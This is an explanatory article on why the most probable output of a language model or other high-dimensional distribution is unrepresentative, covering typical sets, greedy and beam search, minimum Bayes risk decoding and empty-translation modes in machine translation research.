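# Why the most probable or highest-scoring output is unrepresentative in high dimensions

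## Background: the most probable outcome and the typical set

The mode of a probability distribution is its single most probable outcome. It is a fair guide to what usually happens when the distribution covers something simple, such as one roll of a loaded die, but when the distribution covers objects with many parts, such as long texts or images, the mode can look unlike nearly everything the distribution produces. For example, if a die is loaded in favour of six, the most probable exact sequence of a thousand rolls is all sixes, but a thousand rolls will practically never produce it.

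The explanation for why the most probable output is unrepresentative goes back to the founding paper of information theory, Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). A language model defines a probability distribution over an enormous number of possible texts, and an auditor who wants to know how the model usually behaves might look at the single most probable text. Whether this is sensible depends on how that text relates to all the others, which is easiest to see in cases small enough to calculate.

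### The probability of a whole text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands of entries. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The probability of a complete output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*). The final token is a special one that marks the end of the text. If a short answer consists of three tokens, including the end marker, with conditional probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the whole answer has probability 0.09. Outputs of every length therefore belong to a single distribution, whose probabilities add up to 1 if the model is certain to stop eventually.

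The mode of a language model is the complete output for which this product is highest. Listing every candidate to find it is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 texts of 100 tokens. The product shrinks quickly as the text gets longer, even when one token is clearly the most likely at each step. In an example from Aboulalaâ, the most likely token has probability 0.45 at each step, so the sequence that takes it ten times in a row has probability 0.45^10, or about one in 2,900.

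Long products of small probabilities are awkward to handle, so information theory replaces them with sums. The information content of an outcome is the negative logarithm of its probability, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. An outcome of probability 1/2 carries 1 bit, an outcome of probability 1/8 carries 3 bits, and a certain outcome carries none. The information content of a text is the sum of the information contents of its tokens, so the three-token answer carries 1 + 2.32 + 0.15 = 3.47 bits. The mode is the outcome with the least information content, meaning the least surprising one.

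The entropy of a distribution, written H, is the average information content of the outcomes drawn from it:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over all outcomes. Shannon showed that, apart from the choice of unit, no other formula meets three plain requirements. The measure should vary smoothly with the probabilities, it should grow with the number of equally likely options, and it should give the same total when someone splits one choice into two successive ones. Shannon put little weight on this proof and expected the measure to justify itself by its consequences. For a coin, as Krishnamachari (2026), in *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion*, explains, entropy is the average surprise of a toss. It is zero if the coin always lands heads and reaches its maximum of 1 bit if the coin is fair. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has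 an entropy of 0.469 bits per toss.

### One hundred tosses of a biased coin

When a coin that lands heads 90% of the time is tossed 100 times, the most probable exact sequence, or mode, is 100 heads, because heads is the likelier result at every toss. Its probability is 0.9^100, about 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, so it occurs about once in 38,000 runs of 100 tosses. Replacing a head with a tail divides a sequence's probability by nine. The mode is therefore 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, times as probable as any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails.

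But only one series has 100 heads, while 1.7 × 10¹³ series have exactly 10 tails. Together, the series with 10 tails have probability 0.13, about 5,000 times that of the mode. The same calculation for other numbers of tails gives the following results.

| Tails | Information content of one series (bits) | Probability of one series | Number of such series | Probability of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
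| 0 | 15.2 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 0.000027 |
| 5 | 31.0 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.5 × 10⁷ | 0.034 |
| 10 | 46.9 | 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 0.13 |
| 15 | 62.7 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 0.033 |
| 20 | 78.6 | 2.2 × 10⁻²⁴ | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.0012 |
| 100 | 332.2 | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 1 | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |

As the number of tails increases down the table, the probability of each series falls, while the number of series with that many tails rises until 50 tails and then falls. The product of the two is the probability of getting that many tails, which peaks at 10. A series with 10 tails has an information content of 46.9 bits, equal to the entropy of the 100 tosses. About 97% of attempts give between 4 and 16 tails.

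In a case study for users of the statistical software Stan, Carpenter (2017) ran the experiment with a slightly less biased coin that succeeds 80% of the time. In a million simulated series of 100 trials, the most probable series, 100 successes in a row, never appeared, and the highest number of successes was 96.

### The typical set and the equipartition property

The coin is an instance of a general result, and for independent draws the proof takes only a few lines. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent draws from the same distribution p. Independence means that the probability of the whole sequence is p(X₁) × … × p(Xₙ). Take the negative logarithm of both sides and divide by n:

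−(1/n) log₂ p(X₁, …, Xₙ) = (1/n) [−log₂ p(X₁) − … − log₂ p(Xₙ)]

The left side is the sequence's information content per symbol. The right side is the average of n independent random numbers, the information contents of the individual symbols, each with expected value H. By the law of large numbers, this average converges to H as n grows. So for any tolerance δ > 0, the probability that a random sequence of length n has an information content per symbol within δ of H approaches 1 as n grows, a result called the asymptotic equipartition property.

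The sequences that fall within the tolerance make up the typical set. Each has a probability of at least 2^(−n(H+δ)), and their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so there are at most 2^(n(H+δ)) of them. Each also has a probability of at most 2^(−n(H−δ)), so it takes nearly 2^(n(H−δ)) of them to account for almost all the probability. Shannon's working rule was to treat long sequences as if there were only 2^(nH) of them, all equally probable. For the coin, that is about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ of the 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible series.

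With a tolerance of 0.2 bits per toss, the typical set of the coin consists of the series with 4 to 16 tails. The mode, all heads, lies outside it, at 0.152 bits per toss against an entropy of 0.469. The mode also lies outside the typical set for longer series, because it stays at 0.152 bits per toss for any number of tosses n, while the band around 0.469 that holds most of the probability narrows in proportion to 1/√n.

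Series in the typical set can differ greatly in probability, although the word "equipartition" suggests otherwise. In the set just described, a series with 4 tails is about 280 billion times as probable as one with 16. Their probabilities are close only in that their logarithms, divided by n, are close.

The smallest set holding, say, 97% of the probability does contain the mode, since it is built by adding sequences from the most probable down. Shannon proved in a companion theorem that, for any fixed share of the probability between 0 and 1, the number of sequences in such a set also grows roughly as 2^(nH). The sequences near the top of the ranking are so few that including or excluding them barely changes this number.

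A large number of parts does not by itself make the mode rare. If a coin lands heads 99.9% of the time, 100 tosses give 100 heads in about 90% of attempts. Five tosses of the original 90% coin give five heads in 59% of attempts. In both cases the mode is the usual result. The entropy of the whole series is about 1.1 bits for the 99.9% coin and 2.3 bits for the five tosses, compared with 46.9 bits for 100 tosses of the 90% coin. How probable a single outcome can be depends more on this total entropy than on the number of tosses.

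Shannon's theorem extends beyond independent draws to sources in which each symbol depends on earlier ones, provided the source is ergodic. Roughly, this means that all long sequences from the source share the same statistics. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) applies the result to language models and holds that their samples come overwhelmingly from a typical set, though whether real models meet the theorem's conditions is open to dispute.

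### The Gaussian shell

Continuous distributions show the same effect in geometric form. A sample from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions is a list of d independent numbers, each drawn from the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Any exact point has probability zero, so points are compared by probability density instead. At distance r from the origin, the density is proportional to e^(−r²/2), so it is highest at the origin, which is the mode.

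The probability that a sample falls in a region is the density times the region's volume, and in high dimensions there is very little volume near the origin. A thin shell at distance r has volume proportional to r^(d−1). Multiplying this by the standard Gaussian density gives a probability proportional to r^(d−1) e^(−r²/2), which peaks at r = √(d−1), or about √d for large d. The law of large numbers gives the same result. Since r²/d is the average of the squared coordinates, each of which has expected value 1, r is close to √d when d is large.

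When d = 100, the density at the origin is e^50, or about 5 × 10²¹, times the density at radius 10. Yet about 84% of samples have a radius between 9 and 11, and more than 99% have a radius between 8 and 12. These percentages come from the chi-square distribution, which Carpenter notes is the exact distribution of the squared radius. In a simulation by Carpenter, the median distance from the mode in one dimension was 0.7, and some draws were very close to the mode. In 256 dimensions, the median was 16.0, and 99% of the draws lay between about 14 and 18 from the mode.

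The shell does not thicken as the dimension grows. According to the course notes *Gaussian Annulus Theorem*, for any β up to √d, at most 3e^(−cβ²) of the probability lies further than β from the radius √d, where c is a fixed positive constant. In a million dimensions, nearly all samples lie about 1,000 units from the mode, in a layer only a few units thick.

### Representative of what?

The mode's low probability does not make it unrepresentative, because no typical sequence is more probable. Aboulalaâ observes that a random draw almost never lands exactly on the mode. This is right for long sequences with substantial entropy, but it is also true of any other given sequence. For example, each series of 100 fair coin tosses has probability 2^(−100), about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so every series is both a mode and a member of the typical set, and most of them look ordinary.

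Aboulalaâ also has a better argument, which is that the mode differs from random samples in a statistic that one can measure on each series. If each head of the 90% coin scores +1 and each tail −1, long random series have an average score close to 0.8, while the mode, the series of all heads, has an average of 1.

For auditing, an outcome is representative only with respect to a stated statistic, and only if it agrees with most samples on that statistic. For texts, the statistic might be length, the amount of repetition or the presence of harmful content. The all-heads series is representative of the coin on whether heads outnumber tails, but not on whether the series contains any tails, since 99.997% of samples contain at least one. If tails stood for an occasional lapse in a model's behaviour, an auditor who saw only the mode would conclude that the lapse never happens.

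A member of the typical set can still be unrepresentative. A series of 10 tails followed by 90 heads has an information content of 46.9 bits, exactly equal to the entropy, but its run of 90 heads is far longer than the runs in ordinary samples. The point (1, 1, …, 1) is exactly √d from the origin, in the middle of the Gaussian shell, but no one would take it for random noise. *StressDream* (2026), a paper on video models that simulate a robot's surroundings, searches for noise inputs that a Gaussian could plausibly have produced. It argues that likelihood alone does not characterize a typical sample, and that a whole collection of sample statistics should be close to their expected values.

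The mode is closer to random samples than they are to each other. The series of all heads differs from a random series of the 90% coin in 10 places on average, whereas two random series differ from each other in 18. In the Gaussian case, samples lie about √d from the mode at the origin and about √(2d) from one another. Yet the mode resembles none of the samples in the number of tails or in distance from the centre. Carpenter's general point is that "No individual is average". A member of a population who is average in every feature is an outlier, because it is rare to be average in so many features at once. A central point can still be useful, and minimum Bayes risk decoding finds one by choosing the output with the highest average similarity to a model's other outputs.

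### Greedy decoding, beam search and sampling

A decoding method is a rule for generating text from a language model's next-token probabilities. Methods meant to find the mode are called MAP decoding (from "maximum a posteriori"). The simplest is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. This produces the mode for the coin, because the tosses are independent, but it may not for a language model, because the choice of one token changes the probabilities of all the later ones.

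Greedy decoding can miss the mode even when outputs are only two tokens long. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, ten continuations are equally probable, so each complete output that begins with A has probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. After B, one continuation has probability 0.9, so that output has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and is the mode. Greedy decoding takes A at the first step and ends with an output one sixth as probable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this as one of the method's drawbacks, since it misses good sequences that begin with a less probable token.

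The example also shows why an auditor needs to specify which statistic they want. The greedy output begins with A, as 60% of samples do, so it correctly shows how outputs usually begin. The mode begins differently, but it is the complete output that occurs most often.

Beam search is a less short-sighted way to approximate the mode. It keeps a fixed number of partial outputs, extends each by one token, and retains the most probable results. If it kept two partial outputs in the example, it would retain both A and B, compare 0.06 with 0.36 at the next step, and find the mode. In a larger model, it can still miss the mode if the tokens that begin it drop out of the beam early. Adding a token can never raise an output's probability, so beam search tends to favour short outputs, and developers often correct the scores for length. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of decoding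 algorithms, classes greedy decoding as an approximate form of MAP decoding and notes that beam search typically finds more probable sequences. Exact search for the mode is sometimes possible despite the size of the output space.

Ancestral sampling draws each token at random from the model's unaltered probabilities, given the tokens already drawn, and does not try to find the mode. By the multiplication rule, each complete output appears with exactly the probability that the model assigns to it. Aboulalaâ therefore recommends this method for studying the model's distribution. Its weakness in everyday use is that the probabilities of many individually improbable tokens add up. If implausible tokens have a combined probability of 3% at each step, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one, and the rest of the text then builds on the mistake. Deployed systems therefore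 usually cut off the least probable tokens before drawing, so an auditor who wants to know what users see has to sample with the same settings.

One of those settings is the temperature, T, which raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, higher values flatten it, and lower values sharpen it towards the most probable token. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. A modest change can have a large effect on long outputs. At a temperature of 0.5, the coin's chance of heads rises from 90% to 98.8%, and the chance of 100 heads in a row rises from 1 in 38,000 to 29%. Lower temperatures make the coin's mode more likely, but in the two-token example, a temperature of 0.5 reduces the chance of B, the token that begins the mode, from 40% to 31%.

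## The view that the most probable output misdescribes the model

The best-known case against the mode comes from research on machine translation. By the late 2010s, researchers had found that neural systems tended to produce translations that were too short, and that widening the beam, which brings the search closer to the mode, often made them worse. Stahlberg and Byrne found in 2019 that the exact mode was often an empty translation. Researchers mostly attributed these faults either to the design of the models, which build a sentence one token at a time, or to their training, which adjusts a model to make the human translations in its data as probable as possible.

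Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, objected that most of this evidence came from MAP decoding. A researcher who finds a short translation by beam search and concludes that the model underestimates length has assumed that the most probable translation resembles the rest. That assumption can fail, because a distribution can have a short mode and still have the right average length. Eikema and Aziz therefore attributed at least part of the problem to the decision rule, which uses the model's distribution over translations to choose the one the user sees.

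Eikema and Aziz's experiments are now dated. They used small translation models, and Aboulalaâ reports that by 2026 conversational systems no longer used beam search. Their argument still matters for auditing, because anyone who judges a model by its single most probable output assumes that this output is representative, which Eikema and Aziz questioned.

### Comparing references, samples and beam outputs

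Eikema and Aziz trained models to translate German, Sinhala or Nepali to and from English. They had about 5.9 million sentence pairs for German and very few for the other two languages. For each language, they held out 6,000 sentence pairs to test the models on unseen sentences similar to those in the training data.

They compared the human reference translations of these held-out sentences with ancestral samples from the model and with beam search outputs. They measured length and how closely each group matched the training data in its use of single words, adjacent word pairs, and word pairs that may have other words between them.

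Including the samples makes it possible to tell a fault in the model from a fault in the decision rule. The beam outputs were usually shorter than the references, while the lengths of the samples overlapped a fair amount with those of the references. If the samples had also been too short, the model's distribution would have been wrong about length. The beam outputs also matched the training data least well on nearly every word statistic and language pair. The samples sometimes matched it less well than the references did, but in most cases they came close.

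### What a thousand samples contained

Eikema and Aziz then drew 1,000 samples for each input and added up the probabilities of the distinct translations. They did this for the held-out sentences and for separate test sets. The Sinhala and Nepali test sets contained a different kind of text from the training data. Each range below runs from the translation direction with the lowest value to the one with the highest.

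| | Held-out data, all languages | Test sets, German | Test sets, Sinhala and Nepali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the probability that 1,000 samples covered | 16.4% to 57.8% | 6.9% to 9.1% | 0.2% to 0.9% |
| Inputs for which the beam output was among the samples | 54.3% to 92.2% | 44.3% to 49.3% | 4.8% to 8.4% |
| Inputs for which all 1,000 samples differed | 3.3% to 37.0% | 41.5% to 46.7% | 52.1% to 87.3% |

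An output with a probability of one in a thousand has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 samples. So on held-out data, the beam output often had at least about that probability, which makes it uncommon but not extremely rare. On the Sinhala and Nepali test sets, it was missing from the samples for more than nine in ten inputs. An auditor who read only beam outputs there would mostly read texts that sampling almost never produces.

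The empty translation was rarer still. It appeared at least once for 7.2% to 29.1% of the held-out inputs, depending on the direction, and for those inputs it came up about 1.2 times in 1,000 samples. Averaged over all held-out inputs, this is roughly one empty translation in every 3,000 to 12,000 samples. If the empty string was the mode for many of these inputs, as Eikema and Aziz thought possible, an auditor who computed the exact mode would have reported that the model often produces no translation, even though a user who sampled from it would hardly ever have seen this happen.

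### Low probability and unusual statistics

Eikema and Aziz give two reasons for distrusting the mode, one much weaker than the other. The weaker reason is that even the most probable translations have such low probability that the mode is "essentially arbitrary". But low probability alone does not make an outcome unrepresentative, as in the fair coin example. If a model had thousands of almost equally probable good translations, the mode would be arbitrary only in the way that any random sample is, and that would not make it a bad example.

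The better reason for this view is that the beam outputs were unrepresentative of the samples in length and word use. The measurements are of beam search, which only approximates the mode. But where the true mode is the empty string, it is even further from the samples in length than the beam output is.

An unrepresentative output can still be better than a typical one. Eikema and Aziz scored translations with METEOR, which measures word overlap with a human reference and makes some allowance for synonyms and word endings. On average, a single random sample scored below the beam output in every translation direction. The largest gap was for English to German on the test set, where beam search scored 34.9 and a single sample 20.5. Beam search therefore gave users better translations on average, but its outputs made the model's distribution look better than it was. An auditor looking for occasional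 mistranslations would find fewer in beam outputs than the model produces under sampling.

The samples still included good translations. When Eikema and Aziz used the human reference to pick the best sample, fewer than 30 samples were enough to match or beat beam search in most cases. This selection is impossible in real use, where there is no reference, but the result suggested that a better decision rule could find good outputs without searching for the mode.

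Eikema (2024) argues in *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode* that the mode's inadequacy results from asking models to handle unseen contexts, which spreads their probability widely. On this view, a model's mode can be adequate, but we should not expect it to be. Eikema accepts that models for more constrained tasks can learn distributions with adequate modes. This fits the coin examples, in which the mode was the usual result whenever the total entropy was low.

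### Greedy decoding and silence

The argument also applies to images and sound. WaveNet, which DeepMind introduced in 2016, generates a sound wave one point at a time, with many thousands of points for each second of audio. Greedy decoding of a WaveNet produces complete silence, even in text-to-speech systems, where the model receives the words to pronounce.

The consonants "s" and "f" show why the most probable wave can be so quiet. Both are kinds of noise, in which the wave jumps unpredictably above and below zero. If zero is the most likely value at each point, always choosing it removes the noise. Distance from the origin corresponds to loudness, so a real "s" lies on the Gaussian shell and silence lies at the centre. Sampling at even a moderately low temperature makes these consonants sound muffled.

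WaveNet produces silence under greedy decoding, which shows that an output made of likely choices can lack a property that all ordinary outputs share, in this case audible speech. Someone who judged the model by this output would wrongly conclude that it cannot produce speech. The example does not prove that the most probable recording of a sentence is silent, because greedy decoding need not find the mode.

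### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

If the mode is a poor choice, we need another rule for choosing a single output from the distribution. Eikema and Aziz proposed minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which speech recognition and older translation systems had used since the early 2000s. The method requires a utility function u(h, y), the value of answering h when the right answer is y. In translation, u usually measures how similar two sentences are. Since the right answer is unknown, the method uses the model's own samples in its place.

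The procedure starts by drawing N samples y₁, …, y_N from the model, usually by ancestral sampling or with the least probable tokens cut off. Each sample then becomes a candidate h, and the system computes its similarity to every sample in the set. The average of these similarities is the candidate's score, and the candidate with the highest score becomes the output:

ŷ = argmax_h (1/N) [u(h, y₁) + … + u(h, y_N)]

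For example, suppose 25 samples consist of seven empty translations and six copies each of three four-word sentences. The similarity of two sentences is the fraction of the four positions where their words match. An empty translation has similarity 1 to another empty one and 0 to everything else.

| Candidate | Times drawn | Similarity to empty | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Similarity to C | Average over the 25 samples |
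|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |
| A: The talks began yesterday | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| B: The talks started yesterday | 6 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| C: The negotiations started yesterday | 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.54 |

The score of B, for instance, is (6 × 0.75 + 6 × 1 + 6 × 0.75) / 25 = 0.60. MBR therefore returns B, although the empty translation is the most frequent output. Each of the three sentences gains score from its similarity to the other two, while the empty translation gains score only from its own copies. The method works even if all the samples differ, as they often did in Eikema and Aziz's experiments. If one of 1,000 different samples were empty, counting could not separate it from the 999 sensible ones, but its similarity to them would be close to zero.

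In their own test, with 30 samples and METEOR as the utility, MBR beat beam search in six of twelve comparisons, all with Sinhala or Nepali, and lost the other six, including all four with German. The test also used METEOR to measure success, which gave MBR an advantage. The result is better evidence that the samples contain useful information about good translations than that MBR translates better than beam search.

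### When only an exact match has value

MBR also shows what has to be true for the mode to be the right answer. Let the utility be 1 if the candidate is identical to the correct output and 0 otherwise. The expected utility of a candidate h is then

Σ_y p(y) u(h, y) = p(h)

because every term except y = h is zero. The candidate with the highest expected utility is therefore the most probable one, which is the mode. In the example above, exact matching gives the empty translation 7/25 = 0.28 and each of the sentences 6/25 = 0.24, so the empty translation wins.

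MAP decoding is thus a special case of MBR in which the utility function scores a near miss no higher than nonsense. This is sensible for a door code but makes no sense for translation because, as Eikema and Aziz point out, a sentence usually has many acceptable translations. Aboulalaâ goes further and calls maximizing probability the wrong objective. That is too strong as a general rule, since some tasks have a single correct answer, but it is fair for long texts.

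Exact matching makes much more sense when it applies to only part of the output. In self-consistency, a language model works through a problem many times and returns its most frequent final answer. Such consensus voting has given strong results with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, and *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) interprets it as MBR with exact match. The vote adds up the probabilities of all the texts that end in the same answer, however their reasoning is worded. This is like finding the most probable number of tails instead of the most probable series of tosses. An auditor can do the same by sorting samples into categories such as refusals and compliant answers and reporting how often each occurs.

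### How minimum Bayes risk decoding has fared

Distrust of the mode is now a standard reason for using MBR. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) note in *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* that a wider beam can find more probable outputs that are empty, repetitive or copies of the input. The more recent results mostly favour MBR, though they depend heavily on the utility function.

Speech recognition is a fairly clean test because there is usually one correct transcript. *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automated Speech Recognition Tasks* (Jinnai, 2025) compared MBR with beam search on several models. With OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 on clean audiobook recordings, beam search got about 3.6% of words wrong, while MBR got 3.1% wrong with four samples and 2.9% with 64. MBR's utility was BLEU, which counts matching runs of words, and the results were scored by word error rate,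 so the gain did not come simply from optimizing the evaluation measure.

On noisy recordings of meetings, however, MBR raised the error rate from 38.0% to 56.8%. Jinnai attributes this largely to very short utterances. If one sample reads "yeah" and another "yes", BLEU finds no overlap, so the scores hardly distinguish between the candidates. Another model, Wav2Vec 2.0, had distributions so concentrated that random sampling gave the same transcript as greedy decoding, unless the temperature was high enough to ruin the output. MBR therefore had no useful alternatives to choose from, and one greedy transcript does describe that model's usual output.

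Word overlap is a cruder guide to quality for open-ended instructions. In *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) used a second language model as the utility, to grade each of 30 candidates against the others. Across five Llama models, this raised the average win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, by 3.6 percentage points over greedy decoding, while beam search lowered it by 0.5. When the same judge graded each candidate on its own, the gain was only 1.7 points, so agreement among the samples seems to have helped. But the choice also depended on the judge's criteria, and Wu and colleagues drew the candidates at a temperature of 0.3, so the winning output is not a neutral summary of the model's unaltered distribution.

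In translation, MBR tends to improve scores most on the measure it uses as its utility. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) tested this on English to German with 256 candidates in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. When the utility was COMET, a neural network that scores translations, the COMET score rose by 8.0 points over a baseline without MBR, while BLEU fell by 0.5. When the utility was chrF, which compares short runs of characters, all six measures improved, though mostly by about a point or less. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) found similar disagreements between measures for English to Chinese and concluded that it is hard to know whether improvements over greedy decoding are real. The tests support MBR over the mode in many settings, but a large gain on the chosen utility is weak evidence of a better translation.

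MBR also takes a lot of computation. Comparing N candidates with N samples takes N² comparisons, or 4,096 for 64 samples, on top of generating the samples. Jinnai reports that, under mild assumptions, the expected utility of the chosen output approaches the best possible at a rate of 1/√N, so quadrupling the number of samples roughly halves the remaining gap.

Jinnai warns that MBR does not correct a model's own biases. If the model tends to write sentences that are too short, the central candidate will also be too short. This is a drawback for a user, but an auditor would want the bias to remain visible. MBR is better than the mode for this purpose, because the mode can be short even if the model's usual outputs are not.

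But a central output can also hide variety. Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli (2025), in *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, give the example of a customer whose router keeps failing. The model is prompted to write either repair instructions or an email requesting a replacement, and some samples do one and some the other. Standard MBR picks a reply that mixes the two, because that reply has something in common with both groups, even though it should contain only one.

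Eikema and colleagues measured how often MBR picks a poor representative. For each prompt, they had a language model write 25 responses of each of several kinds, such as a single sentence, a paragraph, a list and a table. They then checked whether the MBR choice was also the most central response of its own kind. The two matched in only 36.3% of cases with one common similarity measure and 48.3% with another. The equal mix of kinds was artificial, so these figures don't measure how often the problem arises in ordinary use.

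One of their remedies sorts the samples into groups and applies MBR only within the largest. Another ignores comparisons between very dissimilar outputs. It raised the win rate against GPT-4o from 76.3% to 90.0% on single-turn questions from the benchmark MT-Bench, but lowered it from 71.3% to 70.0% in longer conversations. An auditor may find the grouping more useful than the final choice, because the group sizes show how often the model sends instructions and how often it sends an email.

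## The view that bad modes come from noisy data or model error

Eikema and Aziz showed that sampling rarely produces an empty translation, but researchers first saw empty translations as a sign that the models were faulty. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the exact mode of an English-to-German model for each of the 2,169 sentences in a standard test set. For 51.8% of the sentences, the mode was the empty translation, which contains only the end marker. They blamed the model, and later researchers traced the fault to particular design and training choices. Others have argued that even a faultless model could have an empty mode if its training data contained a little noise.

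### Exact search

An exact search cannot check every possible translation, but it can rule out most of them without looking at them, because adding a token never raises a text's probability. Yoshida's doctoral thesis, *Making the Most of your Model* (2023), gives the example of a search that has found a complete translation with probability 1/5,000. The search can then drop any unfinished translation with a lower probability, along with everything that begins with it. For instance, three opening tokens with conditional probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.03 have a joint probability below 1/5,000.

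Stahlberg and Byrne's program discarded any partial translation whose probability was not above a threshold, which started as the probability of the beam search output. The program extended one partial translation as far as it could before going back to try another, and it raised the threshold whenever it found a more probable complete translation. It tried the end marker first at every step, so it found short complete translations early and could discard more of the rest. Once no partial translation remains above the threshold, the most probable complete translation found is certain to be the mode.

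| Search method | BLEU | Output length relative to the reference | Sentences for which it missed the mode | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, 10 partial outputs | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

Beam search gave good translations largely because it failed to find the mode. Even when it kept 100 partial outputs at each step, it missed the mode for 53.6% of the sentences. For source sentences longer than 40 tokens, the mode was almost always empty. Three other models, with different designs or sizes, had empty modes for 25.8% to 47.7% of the sentences.

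The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) distinguishes search errors, in which the decoder misses the highest-scoring translation, from model errors, in which the model gives a worse translation a higher probability than a better one. By that definition, an empty mode is a model error whatever its cause. Stahlberg and Byrne also checked whether the empty string was an isolated case by requiring translations to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence. Many of the new highest-scoring translations were only slightly longer than the minimum, which suggested a general bias towards short outputs.

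The mode did better in another of their tests, which fixed each translation's length to that of the human reference. Exact search scored 37.9 BLEU on about half of the test set, compared with 37.0 for beam search. The most probable translation of the right length was therefore good.

### Faults in the model and its training

Stahlberg and Byrne list several earlier explanations for the bias towards short outputs. One is that training underestimates the gap between a correct translation and a shorter one. Another is that a model that predicts one token at a time has difficulty allocating probability for all the tokens still to come.

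In *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) removed every pair with an empty side from their English–German training data, yet about half of the outputs were still empty when beam search kept 512 partial outputs. One cause was label smoothing, a common technique against overconfidence. It trains the model to give the correct token a probability of, say, 90% and to spread the other 10% over the rest of the vocabulary. This lowers a translation's score at every token, so longer translations are penalized more.

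Shi and colleagues illustrate the effect with a 20-word translation from German. Without label smoothing, the translation's average natural log-probability per token is −0.40, so its total score is −8.0, higher than the empty translation's −8.94. With smoothing, the average drops to −0.51 and the total to −10.2, below the empty translation's −9.41. Smoothing therefore lowers the 20-word translation's probability from about 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 27,000, and the empty translation's from about 1 in 7,600 to 1 in 12,000.

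Label smoothing cannot be the whole explanation, since 43% of the German-to-English outputs were empty without it. Shi and colleagues found a second cause in the end marker. All sentences end with the same token, so learning to end a sentence after 10 or 20 words also makes the model more likely to end one at the first position. They gave each sentence length its own end marker and exempted these markers from smoothing, and the share of empty German-to-English outputs fell from 52.5% to 2.5%. The outputs were still only 74% as long as the references, so some of the bias toward short outputs remained.

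In *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space*, Peters and Martins (2021) replaced softmax, the usual formula for turning a model's scores into probabilities, with entmax. Softmax gives every token some probability, while entmax can give implausible tokens a probability of exactly zero. Across six translation directions, they counted how often the empty string was more probable than the beam search output. With softmax, this happened for 4% to 23% of sentences, and label smoothing at its usual strength raised the range to 22% to 54%. With entmax and no smoothing, it happened for less than 1%, and the translations scored better than those from unsmoothed softmax in all six directions.

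These experiments show that small technical choices can change the mode completely while barely affecting what a user sees. In Shi and colleagues' German-to-English model, using separate end markers cut the average probability of an empty output from about 1 in 12,000 to less than 1 in 10 trillion, a change that a user who sampled a few hundred translations would probably not notice.

Kulikov, Welleck and Cho (2021), in *Mode recovery in neural autoregressive sequence modeling*, studied where the most probable sequences get lost between the source of the data and the final output. They built artificial languages with seven tokens and a maximum length of ten, which allowed about 12 million sequences, few enough to compute the probability of each one. They then drew training data from a known distribution, trained a model on that data and decoded from the model.

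Their measure, the mode recovery cost, is how far down a distribution's ranking one has to go to find all of the k most probable sequences of another distribution. If k is 3 and a model ranks the three sequences 1st, 2nd and 40th, the value is 40. A perfect match would give 3.

Some of the true top sequences were lost before any training, because a finite sample does not reproduce the true ranking. Training generally added to the loss, and neither beam search nor sampling recovered all of the model's own top sequences. The losses were worst when the true distribution combined regular patterns with exceptions, meaning sequences that were probable for no systematic reason. Kulikov and colleagues designed this mixture to resemble real data, but their languages are tiny, so the result shows that such losses can happen but does not measure how large they are for real text.

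### Low-entropy distractors

*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) argues that a model can have a bad mode even if it has learned the distribution behind its training data perfectly. The cause is what the paper calls low-entropy distractors, a rare kind of bad output with so few variants that one can become the mode. Good outputs may be far more common as a group, but their probability is spread over many texts.

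Suppose that there are M equally likely good outputs and K equally likely bad ones, and that a fraction ε of the data is bad. A perfect model gives each good output a probability of (1 − ε)/M and each bad one a probability of ε/K. A bad output is the mode when

ε/K > (1 − ε)/M

Multiplying both sides by MK gives εM > K − εK, and therefore

ε > K/(M + K)

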